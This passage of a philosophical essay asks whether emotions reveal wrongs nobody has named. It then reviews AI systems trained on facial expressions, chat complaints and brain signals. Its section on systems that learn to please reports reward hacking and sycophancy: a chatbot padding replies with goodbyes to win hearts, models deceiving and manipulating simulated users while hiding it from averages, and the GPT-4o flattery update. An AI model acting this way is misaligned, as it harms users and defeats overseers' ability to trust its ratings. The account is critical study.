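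Harrison's work casts doubt on the claim about insulation. She describes a xenophobe who is suspicious of a stranger only because he already believes that people from the stranger's ethnic group are untrustworthy. His suspicion cannot serve as a check on that belief, because the belief produced it.

Oppression can also distort its victims' feelings. Harrison imagines a man from a racial minority whose colleagues and neighbors keep mispronouncing his name. He rightly feels indignant, because he has come to see this as disrespect for his culture. But he also feels guilty when he corrects people, and he admires white acquaintances far too much for getting the name right. His social position has made him better at noticing the insult but worse at judging what he owes people for avoiding it.

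Harrison concludes that we should not ask whether his emotions are reliable in general, because his indignation may be trustworthy even if his guilt is not. This seems right, and it fits Raquel, whose pride and anger conflict. It also means that Silva's claim about social position is too broad to help either of them decide which feeling to believe.

When an emotion really is independent of belief, it is also harder to correct. The same independence that might keep sexist assumptions from changing Raquel's anger would also keep a phobia from changing when the person learns the facts.

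### Who is well placed when the wrong has no name?

Raquel's case is easy to classify because we already know that groping is related to the unequal power of men and women. Anyone who agreed with the judges of the 1970s that such conduct was a personal matter would have had no reason to think women as a group were well placed to judge it.

Ines, the trainee nurse whose supervisor keeps asking her to tell families about her brother's death, is a harder case. If the relevant group is people who know grief, it includes the families, who are grateful to her. If it is junior staff who can hardly refuse a request, it excludes the families and the supervisor, and her anger looks more credible. To choose between these groups, we would have to know what is wrong with the supervisor's conduct, which is what we hoped her anger would help us find out.

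Silva could answer that nobody needs to identify the group. On her theory, Ines's belief is justified if the facts about reliability are as they should be, whether or not anyone knows them. This position is consistent, but it provides no advice for Ines. Silva acknowledges that she offers neither the person who has an outlaw emotion nor an observer a way to tell whether it is fitting. Her theory also implies that Raquel's belief could be justified even if the man had been visually impaired and had touched her by accident. Silva does not find this worrying, because ordinary emotions sometimes justify false beliefs too.

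Social position may also not be enough. Walter and Mossner (2026) report in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* that standpoint theorists generally agree that people achieve a standpoint, often through struggle, and that nobody gets one just by being a woman or being Black. They disagree about whether a person has to be oppressed to achieve one. Raquel's friends are women, yet they are excited or jealous. If nearly all women in a society have learned to be flattered by groping, the belief that groping is fine might be about as common among women as among men, and Silva's rule would then not exclude it.

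Walter and Mossner argue that some of what oppressed people know is essentially emotional, so outsiders cannot fully grasp it by detached reasoning. If so, outsiders will often have to take a victim's word for it. That may be right, but it leaves them with fewer ways to notice when she is mistaken. Walter and Mossner also define outlaw emotions as *fitting* responses to unequal power. By this definition, people can always trust an outlaw emotion, but they must first determine whether what they feel is one.

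Silva's rule gives even less guidance on victims who cannot hold the relevant beliefs. A hen in a crowded cage may be distressed, but she has no opinion about farming that we could compare with the farmer's. Suppose a visitor feels revulsion at the cage, although he has always believed that such cages are acceptable. To justify trusting his feeling despite that belief, Silva would need some group of humans well placed to judge how people treat hens. The farm workers see the most, but they also have reasons not to mind. Infants and people with severe dementia raise the same problem. Silva was writing about the oppression of people who can form beliefs about it, so this problem limits how far we can extend her theory but does not show that the theory is mistaken.

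### Jaggar's test

Jaggar suggests that an emotion is appropriate if it is characteristic of a society in which all humans, and "perhaps some non-human life", thrive, or if it helps to bring such a society about. This test does not depend on who holds which beliefs. For example, it is appropriate to feel joy in using one's creative powers, and anger when people are denied the freedom to use theirs.

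This test handles some of the cases that are difficult for Silva. The visitor's revulsion at the cage might help bring about a society in which hens thrive. We also don't need to decide which group Ines belongs to before asking whether she could thrive in a hospice that uses her grief in this way.

However, Jaggar admits that her suggestion is "extremely vague" and may be close to a tautology. People who disagree about whether something is unjust will probably also disagree about whether it would exist in a society where everyone thrives. To settle such disputes, she appeals to the perspective of subordinated people, which she considers less partial and distorted than that of the dominant class. This is much the same claim that Silva relies on. It doesn't help with the hens, since they cannot tell anyone how things look to them.

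Her test also conflates an emotion's accuracy with its usefulness. Suppose employees become furious with a manager who has done nothing wrong, and their fury leads the company to adopt an excellent policy on harassment. Their anger helped improve the workplace, but it was still mistaken about the manager.

Jaggar accepts that subordinated people's emotions can be self-deceptive, rest on inaccurate perceptions, or be shaped by oppressive values. She asks only that people take discordant emotions seriously instead of suppressing them. This is good advice, but people would do better to overcome some discordant emotions.

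### False alarms

Later generations came to share most of the outlaw emotions that philosophers discuss. This makes such emotions look more trustworthy than they are, because few people write about unease that proved groundless and was forgotten.

Disgust has a particularly bad record as a moral guide. In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass defended it in his essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance". Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included incest between father and daughter and eating human flesh. He thought the horror many people felt at human cloning expressed the same kind of wisdom.

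Kass's argument has nearly the same form as the feminist one. In both, a person feels strongly that something is wrong, cannot fully explain why, and is told that the feeling may reveal something her theories leave out. Anyone who accepts this argument in Raquel's case has to explain why it doesn't also support Kass.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that indignation, unlike disgust, can be a proper basis for law. Indignation concerns harm or injury, so an indignant person can tell others what the harm is, and they can look into it. In her view, disgust is about contamination and expresses a wish to escape reminders that we are animals who decay and die. She thinks dominant groups protect themselves from these reminders by projecting them onto other people, such as Jews, women and gay men.

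This separates Raquel from Kass, since her anger is about what a man did to her. But sorting feelings by type is a rough method. Jaggar's outlaw emotions include revulsion at how people treat children and animals, and Tolstoy felt repugnance as well as horror at the guillotine. In these cases the disgust seems to depend on the suffering. Anger can also be mistaken, as it may have been for the customer's wife who complained about Connie Korbel's legs. Asking what a particular feeling depends on is probably more useful than asking whether it is disgust or anger.

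When the woman in the fur hat jerked her coat away from Audre Lorde, she felt the kind of thing that Jaggar, borrowing the philosopher Irving Thalberg's phrase, calls "visceral racism". In a sincere egalitarian, such a feeling would be recalcitrant, just as Raquel's anger is. So when a feeling survives someone's best judgment, we can't tell from its persistence alone whether the feeling or the judgment is at fault.

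Resentment at losing a privilege is harder to recognize because it is, or seems to be, about unfairness. A man who loses a promotion under new and fairer rules may feel the same resentment as a man who loses one to favoritism. Silva would say the first man is not well placed to judge, but he may sincerely believe he belongs to the oppressed group. In a 2011 study, the psychologists Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers found that white Americans on average rated bias against white people as a bigger problem than bias against Black people. To find out whether the man's complaint is justified, we would have to look at who applied for the promotion and why the employer chose someone else. His resentment is a reason to check, which is roughly the role Brady gives to emotions.

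### When nobody feels anything

A feeling can at least draw attention to a possible wrong, but some victims feel nothing unusual. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of the widows said so, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The widows had apparently come to expect very little and judged their health accordingly.

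Philosophers call people's preferences *adaptive* when those preferences have adjusted to what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose feelings have adapted completely will have no outlaw emotions for Silva's theory or Jaggar's test to use.

We should be careful about explaining away someone's contentment like this. An outsider who calls a housewife's satisfaction adaptive may just disagree with her about what makes a good life, and Silva allows that the satisfaction might survive feminist reflection. The widows' case is stronger because their health did not depend on their opinion of it. Doctors could examine them and compare the results with what the widows had said.

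Some people have the feelings but hide them. Jaggar observes that subordinated people, especially those who live close to their masters, often deceive others about their emotions, and sometimes themselves, in order to survive. She thinks women may do this less than other groups because caring for people has made them good at recognizing hidden emotions. Her essay gives little evidence for this generalization, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the women in Ithaca who said they had joked and laughed for years.

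Bystanders' feelings have gaps too. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much money to help one hungry girl, shown in a photograph, as to help millions of people described in statistics. A larger replication did not find this difference, so the strength of the effect is unclear. But people's distress is not a million times greater for a million victims than for one. It also tends to fade with repetition, which can allow nurses to keep working but can also lead slaughterhouse workers to stop noticing the animals' suffering.

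Sometimes the victim does not know that anything has happened. In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without asking her, and laboratories around the world later grew and sold them. She died that year without finding out. If the doctors wronged her, neither her feelings nor anyone else's at the time would have shown it.

### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known case of a feeling that overrides a bad morality is fictional and comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or Black, Huck cannot turn Jim in and says the man is white. Afterward he believes he has done wrong. Twain described the episode as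 a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience, in which conscience loses.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's decision about whether to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, as a contest between sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow feeling, and a morality whose principles are bad. Sympathy wins, and Bennett is glad. But according to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), he also regards this as a victory of irrationality over reason, because all the reasons Huck can think of favor turning Jim in.

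The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck Finn deserves credit for protecting Jim. Huck has spent days talking with Jim and has seen what Jim hopes for and fears. In Arpaly's view, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never put this into words, and protects him for that reason. He is therefore responding to what makes the act right. James Montmarquet objects that Huck cannot deserve praise for helping Jim when he does not believe he ought to. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck and compares what he does with our everyday moral responses to other people.

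Whether to trust a feeling like Huck's sympathy for Jim depends more on where it came from than on whether he deserves praise for it. If Huck was merely soft-hearted, he was lucky that his sympathy went to Jim, and it might have gone to a slave catcher with a sad story. If Arpaly is right, his sympathy reflects knowledge of Jim that most people in his town lacked, which makes it better evidence than their contempt.

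Huck doesn't treat his sympathy for Jim as evidence. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. His guilt and his sympathy cancel out, so he decides that in future he will do whatever is handiest. Tolstoy gave up his theory of progress because of what he felt at the execution. Huck, by contrast, protects Jim but keeps his town's theory of slavery and gives up on trying to be good, which shows that a feeling can make someone act well without teaching him anything.

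Huck also lives in a society where some people already call slavery wrong. He knows this, because he worries that people will call him a "low-down Abolitionist", but he has never considered that the abolitionists might be right.

Bennett warns that sympathy can conflict with good moralities as well as bad ones. For example, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted only on sympathy, she would keep hold of him, and he might not get treatment. Bennett advises people to revise principles that keep requiring them to do what their sympathies resist, and to rely on principles when sympathy is shortsighted.

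Bennett's other two examples are people who failed to make this correction. Heinrich Himmler, who organized the murder of millions of Jews, apparently felt some sympathy for his victims. Bennett mentions his nausea and stomach convulsions. But Himmler considered this sympathy a weakness that his duty required him to overcome. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that God would torment sinners forever, and approved of it without any sign of pity. Edwards seems to have lacked even the sympathy that Himmler could have heeded.

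### Checking a feeling

Deonna and Teroni suggest finding out what a feeling responds to by asking how it would change if the facts were different. Their example is Jane, who gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had pushed her or read her private emails, but not if it had been an accident or he had apologized at once. This pattern suggests that her anger responds to offenses and not just to pain. Raquel can try this without any concept of harassment. If her anger would vanish on learning that the man could not see her, it is probably about his disregard for her. Similarly, if someone disgusted by a gay couple would feel the same after learning that the two men are happy and harm nobody, his disgust is not about harm. People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, though, and Jane would have to notice that stepping on feet and reading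 emails have something in common.

People can also allow for their known weaknesses. Deonna and Teroni describe someone who gets angry when a child tells him he looks old, and who should hold back from concluding that the child has insulted him. A man who attends anger management classes every week has good reason to doubt his sense that people keep offending him. But this caution can do harm if the belief in the weakness comes from prejudice. Jaggar's isolated women already believe that they are paranoid, and they will distrust their fear most when it is accurate. If Raquel has usually been right about which men to avoid, that record is a better guide than her friends' opinion that she is oversensitive.

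Harrison would ask how the person learned to react that way. She cites an experiment in which children from physically abusive homes recognized anger in a forming facial expression earlier than other children did. They were no better at recognizing other expressions, and they did not see anger everywhere. Harrison infers that their fear of angry faces is probably trustworthy, because painful experience taught them what usually followed. A woman who has seen sexual jokes lead colleagues to ignore her work may have learned in the same way that the jokes are offensive. Such experience is a better basis for trust than group membership, which Harrison says is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of learning. But this basis for trust will not help someone who has had no such experience. A prejudiced person may also think that experience has taught him whom to fear, so we would have to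 check what actually happened to him.

Comparing experiences with other people in the same position has the best record as a check on feelings about wrongs that have no name yet. The women in Lin Farley's class had both feelings and job losses in common, and an outsider can verify the job losses. But a group can also talk itself into a grievance, as the rioters at the US Capitol did, so agreement is stronger evidence when people reacted independently before they met.

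None of this is available to a hen, but people can still find out what matters to her. Researchers have found that a hen about to lay will push through a heavy door or squeeze through a narrow gap to reach a nest. Her behavior is much better evidence about the cage than a visitor's revulsion, because it comes from the hen. People would still have to argue among themselves about whether keeping her from a nest wrongs her.

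## What have AI systems learned from people's reactions so far?

Engineers have tried to teach AI systems about people through facial expressions, complaints and brain signals, much as researchers learned that a nest matters to a hen by watching what she will do to reach one. Most of these systems have learned whether somebody is pleased with a robot, a drawing or a chatbot's answer, which falls short of learning whether anyone has been wronged.

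### Turning a reaction into a score

To learn from a reaction such as a frown, a system first has to record it, usually with a camera or in a log of messages. A program then converts the reaction to a number, perhaps −1 for displeasure and +1 for pleasure. Finally, the system adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers, often through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that bring the most reward.

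Mapping people's reactions to numbers is difficult because a frown has no set numerical value. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) got around this by assigning points to each event in advance. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did, but nobody asked them to teach it. The researchers filmed their faces and trained a neural network to predict the points from the film.

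The network ranked the three kinds of event better than chance. Six of the researchers tried the same task, watching the faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects. Only one did significantly better than chance. The network then guided taxis live, using the faces of ten new viewers, and nine of the ten taxis did better than one that drove at random.

This shows that faces carry some information about how things are going. But the network learned to recognize outcomes that the researchers had already scored. If the taxi had splashed a pedestrian and a viewer had winced, her wince would have been noise in the training data, because the score did not cover pedestrians.

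In earlier work, people supplied the scores themselves. TAMER is a method for training a program through a person's approval and disapproval. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used it with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data of 498. The visitors trained a character in a Mario video game by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. Only the keypresses trained the character. Afterward, the researchers trained a network to tell which key a visitor had pressed from two seconds of video of the visitor's face.

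The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who had simply played, against about 50% by chance, and 78% of the time for visitors who were competing with family or friends and believed that their faces also counted. Competition accounted for much of the difference, perhaps because it made people feel more. Telling visitors to use their faces also helped, but it led them to exaggerate, so their faces were partly a deliberate message, much like the keypress. In a simulation, a character learned clearly better from the predicted keypresses than from random feedback only when the predictions came from the visitors who were both competing and told to use their faces.

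In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) went further toward having a program learn preferences that nobody had spelled out. They first found that people smiled more at computer-generated sketches they rated highly and frowned more at those they rated poorly. They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and adjusted the drawing program to produce more smiles. In blind comparisons, people chose the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times. The adjusted program drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

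The researchers still had to decide that smiles were good, and people weren't always smiling at the drawings. Some smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings, or at their own face on the webcam. One person smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble.

### Dissatisfaction in chat logs

Chatbots now provide far more reaction data than museum experiments can. Users rarely rate an answer, but they often rephrase a question, point out a mistake or complain. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in these conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

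Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn from these complaints. A stronger model rewrote answers that users had disliked, either from scratch or using what the user had complained about, and the researchers trained smaller models on the new answers. Using the complaint usually helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote to test chatbots. But it made results worse in every comparison on WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users. One of the small models scored lower than it had before the training. The researchers suggest that the harder requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

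Praise was a poor guide for a different reason. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users congratulated a model for harmful answers it should have refused to give. The people those answers might have hurt were not in the conversation, so they could not react. A system that learns only from its users will miss harm to these people, however well it reads the users' feelings.

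*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on users' dissatisfaction because it is more common than satisfaction. About 12% of conversations in its data contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contained signs of satisfaction. For each answer that had disappointed a user, the model being trained wrote a new answer after seeing the complaint. Training then made the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. The larger of two models improved from 55.1 to 58.4 on WildBench. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 36.7% to 48.8%.

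These gains are larger and more consistent than those of Liu and colleagues. But the dissatisfaction labels came from GPT-4, which applied criteria learned from conversations that users had rated. The results show that such labels help improve answers, but not that they match what users felt.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, with users who had themselves marked which of ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages in the English data, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The researchers measured how well various methods could pick out these messages without too many false alarms. Random guessing would score 17.8% on this measure, and the best methods scored about 33%.

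Not all of the gain comes from users' reactions. One of the best methods scored 33.1% when it saw only the user's message and 32.0% when it saw only the chatbot's answer, so the user's reaction added almost nothing to what that method could predict from the answer. Some other methods improved considerably when they compared a message with the same user's previous one, since a sudden change of style can be a sign of annoyance, as when one dissatisfied user just wrote "SHORTER". But this comparison gave no clear advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, for which the researchers had 6 to 26 conversations each.

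So even when people have the words to complain and nothing to fear from a chatbot, their dissatisfaction is hard to detect in what they write. Lou Edelman, whose employer threatened her with a lawsuit, had much stronger reasons than chatbot users do to keep her feelings out of the record.

Reactions have the advantage of being plentiful. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed messages that 372 Google software developers sent to a coding assistant. An automatic classifier found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of the interactions, while the developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in only 0.6%. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the classifier 75% of the time. They used the results to monitor the assistant rather than to train it. Developers who sounded more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant again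 over the following four weeks, so the classifier picked up some of the discontent that people act on without reporting it.

### Brain signals and videos

People have less control over their brain activity than over their words or faces, which is one reason engineers have tried to use it. When someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes this response as automatic and involuntary, so a system can use it without interrupting the person.

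*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports on adding these signals to the reward for a robot manipulation task. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without the signals and up to 37% with them. When the signals counted most heavily, success fell to 14%. The results varied so widely that some of these differences may be due to chance.

Blood flow in the brain changes more slowly, but a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead can measure it. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple games. The programs they watched were set to make mistakes some of the time. Classifiers used the recordings to distinguish good performance from bad with an average F1 score of 67% (F1 penalizes both missed cases and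 false alarms). The score fell to 46% when the classifiers distinguished good, mediocre and terrible performance.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot learn to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. The robot learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, but adding the signal to the reward had no effect. The benefit shrank when the researchers mixed random noise into the signal, which is good evidence that it came from the brain data.

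The signal represented how close the robot's action came to the best available one. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that a person watching might have judged the action differently. Error signals might help detect unnamed wrongs, because someone could have one before she can say what is wrong, but they probably depend on what she expects. A waitress whose boss gropes her on every shift has stopped being surprised by it, so her brain might respond more strongly to a dropped tray.

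Other researchers try to predict how people will feel about a video from the video itself. In 2022, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released more than 60,000 videos that people had labeled with their emotional responses or sense of well-being. Yaragoppa and Siddharth (2025), in *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling*, predict viewers' emotions from the number and size of the eye-catching regions on the screen. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026), on the pleasure videos give people, separates the emotions a video conveys from those its viewers feel. For example, a video of a sobbing child conveys sadness, but a viewer may feel pity, irritation or little at all.

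All this work uses viewers' feelings as the signal, and viewers can enjoy seeing someone mistreated. A system trained on the reactions of the factory workers who laughed hysterically at the phrase "sexual harassment" would have predicted that harassment is funny.

### Has any system learned about moral wrongs?

None of the systems described so far used people's reactions to learn that an action was morally wrong. The reactions indicated points in a game, approval of a drawing, a robot's errors, a viewer's emotions or dissatisfaction with an answer. These can be completely unrelated to whether an action is wrong. When Ines tells the families in the hospice about her brother's death, they feel better and thank her. A system that learned from their satisfaction would advise her supervisor to keep asking her to do this.

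Two works about social norms come closer to morality. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) presents a system that learns norms from what people tell it. The article notes that reactions are also evidence of norms, as when a mother shakes her head after her child yells in a store, but the system does not learn from them. The article also warns that such a system could learn outdated ideas about gender, and argues that moral norms need more support than facts about what people do.

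*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes that AI systems should learn to predict which actions a community would punish, as people do when they feel shame at breaking a rule. The article treats this as separate from learning what individuals prefer, which is useful because we can prefer something without thinking that anyone who withholds it has wronged us. But communities seldom punish wrongs that they have no concept of. In Edelman's workplace, a system could have learned to predict only the punishment for reporting her boss.

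### What a face does not tell

All the systems that read faces depend on a link between expressions and feelings that is weaker than many engineers assumed. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but usually do something else with their faces. People also scowl when they are not angry, such as when they are concentrating. This conclusion is about how often expressions and feelings occur together, so it does not depend on Barrett's theory that people construct emotions out of concepts. A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols also found that people often feel an emotion without showing the expression that supposedly goes with it.

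Some evidence supports the other side. Also in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyze about six million videos from 144 countries and found that certain expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks displays. This suggests that facial expressions can indicate what kind of occasion a person is attending. They are weaker evidence of how the person feels, because a wedding guest who dreads the marriage may smile for the camera like everyone else.

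Smiles are an especially unreliable signal. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Jaques and colleagues cite an experiment in which many people smiled when something frustrated them, much as Lin Farley laughed while hiding her anger.

Emotion recognition can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. People are known to make similar errors. If a program reports anger in Black people's faces whatever they feel, people who rely on it will learn to discount those reports, even when someone is angry about a real wrong.

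Cui and colleagues warn that a mapping may work badly for people underrepresented in the training data, and recommend training on the particular person. That would help with someone whose face is unusual, but not if she hides her feelings from the person filming her.

### Systems that learn to please

A system rewarded for getting a reaction can find ways to produce it without doing what the reaction was supposed to indicate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, observed this at Meta, where users put a heart on about one in a thousand chatbot messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to reward the chatbot.

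In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages with that word had been twice as likely as others to get one. A version that gave hearts less weight received 9.7% more of them and lost only 4% in helpfulness, without the repeated goodbyes.

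Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Han and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are having a bad day. The ordinary chatbot offers sympathy and asks what is on the user's mind. The answer with the higher predicted chance of a heart offers encouragement and a list of resources, but doesn't ask the question. Louisa, the eighteen-year-old who could say only that serving beer made her "uptight", would probably have needed the question more than the encouragement.

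In a 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams and colleagues, some language models trained on the approval of simulated users learned to deceive or manipulate them to get good ratings, for example by encouraging a recovering addict to take drugs. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with almost everyone else, so an average rating would reveal little about the manipulation. The users were language models, so the experiment does not show how often such manipulation would work on real people.

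On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

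Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard measurements looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later said this had been the wrong decision. The testers' unease was a better guide than the users' approval because the testers' job was to look for problems, while many of the users were enjoying the flattery. A system that only added up everyone's reactions would have given more weight to the users' approval.

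### The European ban at work and in schools

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some of these methods in workplaces and educational institutions, where many unnamed wrongs occur. AI systems may not be used to infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In other settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

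The Act gives two main reasons for the ban: the doubtful scientific basis of emotion recognition and the unequal power between employers and employees or schools and students. The second reason would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. An employer who could detect resentment might look into its cause, but could also use it to decide whom to dismiss. At Cornell, a camera that detected Carmita Wood's distress would have sent the information to the institution that had already failed to give her a transfer.

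The ban covers only inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices, movements or typing rhythm. According to guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, it does not cover analyzing the content of written text. The ban would stop an employer from using a camera to look for distress in an employee's face, but not from running her emails through a program like the one Nam and colleagues used on developers' messages.

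## Could a system trained on reactions register a wrong no one has named?

Nobody designed the existing systems to look for wrongs, so their results don't show whether a system could find one. Five things would have to go right for engineers to build a system that, without being told what sexual harassment is, would have noticed what was happening to Carmita Wood.

For such a system to register an unnamed wrong, the victims would have to react, which Henrietta Lacks could not do because nobody told her about her cells. They would have to show the reaction where the system could record it, but Lin Farley laughed and hid her anger. The system would then have to link the reaction to its cause. Wood's doctors knew about the pain in her arm, but there is no sign that they connected it with the professor. The system would have to distinguish wrongs from bad luck, embarrassment and mere dislike,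 which also make people frown. Finally, what it learned would have to affect what it did. Some of OpenAI's testers said that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt off, and the company released it anyway.

The system misses the wrong if any step fails. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, the system would find only about a third of the wrongs.

### A thousand episodes in an office

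An invented example shows how much reactions could add to what people say. A company has records of 1,000 requests that managers made to employees. In 100 of them, the manager praised the employee's generosity in front of her colleagues before asking her to give up a day off, which made it hard for her to refuse. Suppose this wrongs the employees, but nobody has a concept for the wrong.

A panel reads descriptions of all the episodes and says which managers acted wrongly. It condemns 5 of the 100 episodes that involve the unnamed pressure and 45 of the other 900, perhaps because some managers were rude. So 10% of the condemned episodes involve the pressure, the same share the company would expect if it picked episodes at random, which means the verdicts carry no information about the pressure.

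Employees show distress in 60 of the 100 episodes that involve the pressure and in 90 of the other 900, where they may have had a headache or a looming deadline. Of the 150 distressed episodes, 60 involve the pressure, so visible distress raises the probability that an episode involves it from 10% to 40%. If the employees hide most of their distress and show it in only 20 of the 100 episodes, the probability rises only to 20 in 110, or about 18%.

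| Signal | Among the 100 episodes with pressure | Among the other 900 | Probability of pressure, given the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel condemns the manager | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| The employee shows distress | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| The employee shows distress, but most victims hide it | 20 | 90 | 18% |

If the victims showed distress in only 10 of the 100 episodes, the company would learn nothing from a distressed face. If they showed it in fewer than 10, a distressed face would be evidence against the pressure. This could easily happen in an office where employees can safely sigh about a deadline but not about their manager.

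Only someone who already knew which 100 episodes involved the pressure could calculate these percentages. The system has no such list, because nobody can label a wrong they have no concept of. But if it had records of the praise as well as the requests, it could find that distress follows 60% of the requests that come after public praise and only 10% of the rest. It could then use this pattern to pick out the 40 episodes in which the employee was pressured but showed no distress.

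Records from many employees would help even when most victims hide what they feel. Suppose that one manager in ten always makes requests in this way, and that employees react independently of each other. If 20 of the 100 employees who have dealt with a manager show distress, when 10 would be normal, there is about a 90% chance that he is one of those managers. Each of the 20 might think, as Wood did, that she is alone, but a system with everyone's records could detect the pattern.

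Suppose instead that in the 100 episodes a gay employee mentions his husband, and his colleagues look uncomfortable in 60 of them. Everything else stays the same, including the 90 distressed episodes among the other 900. The system would again arrive at 40%, and with more records it would become more confident, correctly, that something about these episodes upsets people. But because the counts are identical, it could not learn from reactions alone that the first pattern points to a wrong and the second to a prejudice.

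The system could also check whether people react the same way when one detail changes. Perhaps nobody minds when a straight colleague mentions his wife. But the distress in the first office may also depend on who is involved, since employees might not mind if a colleague of their own rank praised them and asked the same favor. We think rank matters to whether a request is fair, and that sexual orientation does not matter to whether a man may mention his spouse. A system cannot reach these moral judgments by counting negative reactions.

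It might also record how the gay employee feels when the room goes quiet. But he is one person, and in a system that adds up reactions, his colleagues' reactions would outweigh his.

### Inferring what people want from how they react

A distress score leaves out what the distress is about. Some psychologists have built models that try to recover this by using a person's reaction to infer what she wanted and believed.

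Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, used this formula:

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

The left side is the probability that a person has belief B and desire D, given her action A, the outcome O, her reaction R₀ before she knows the outcome, and her reaction R₁ afterward. It is proportional to the product of four probabilities. From right to left, they are how likely she was to have that belief and desire to begin with and, if she had them, how likely she was to act as she did, to react as she did while waiting, and to react as she did to the outcome.

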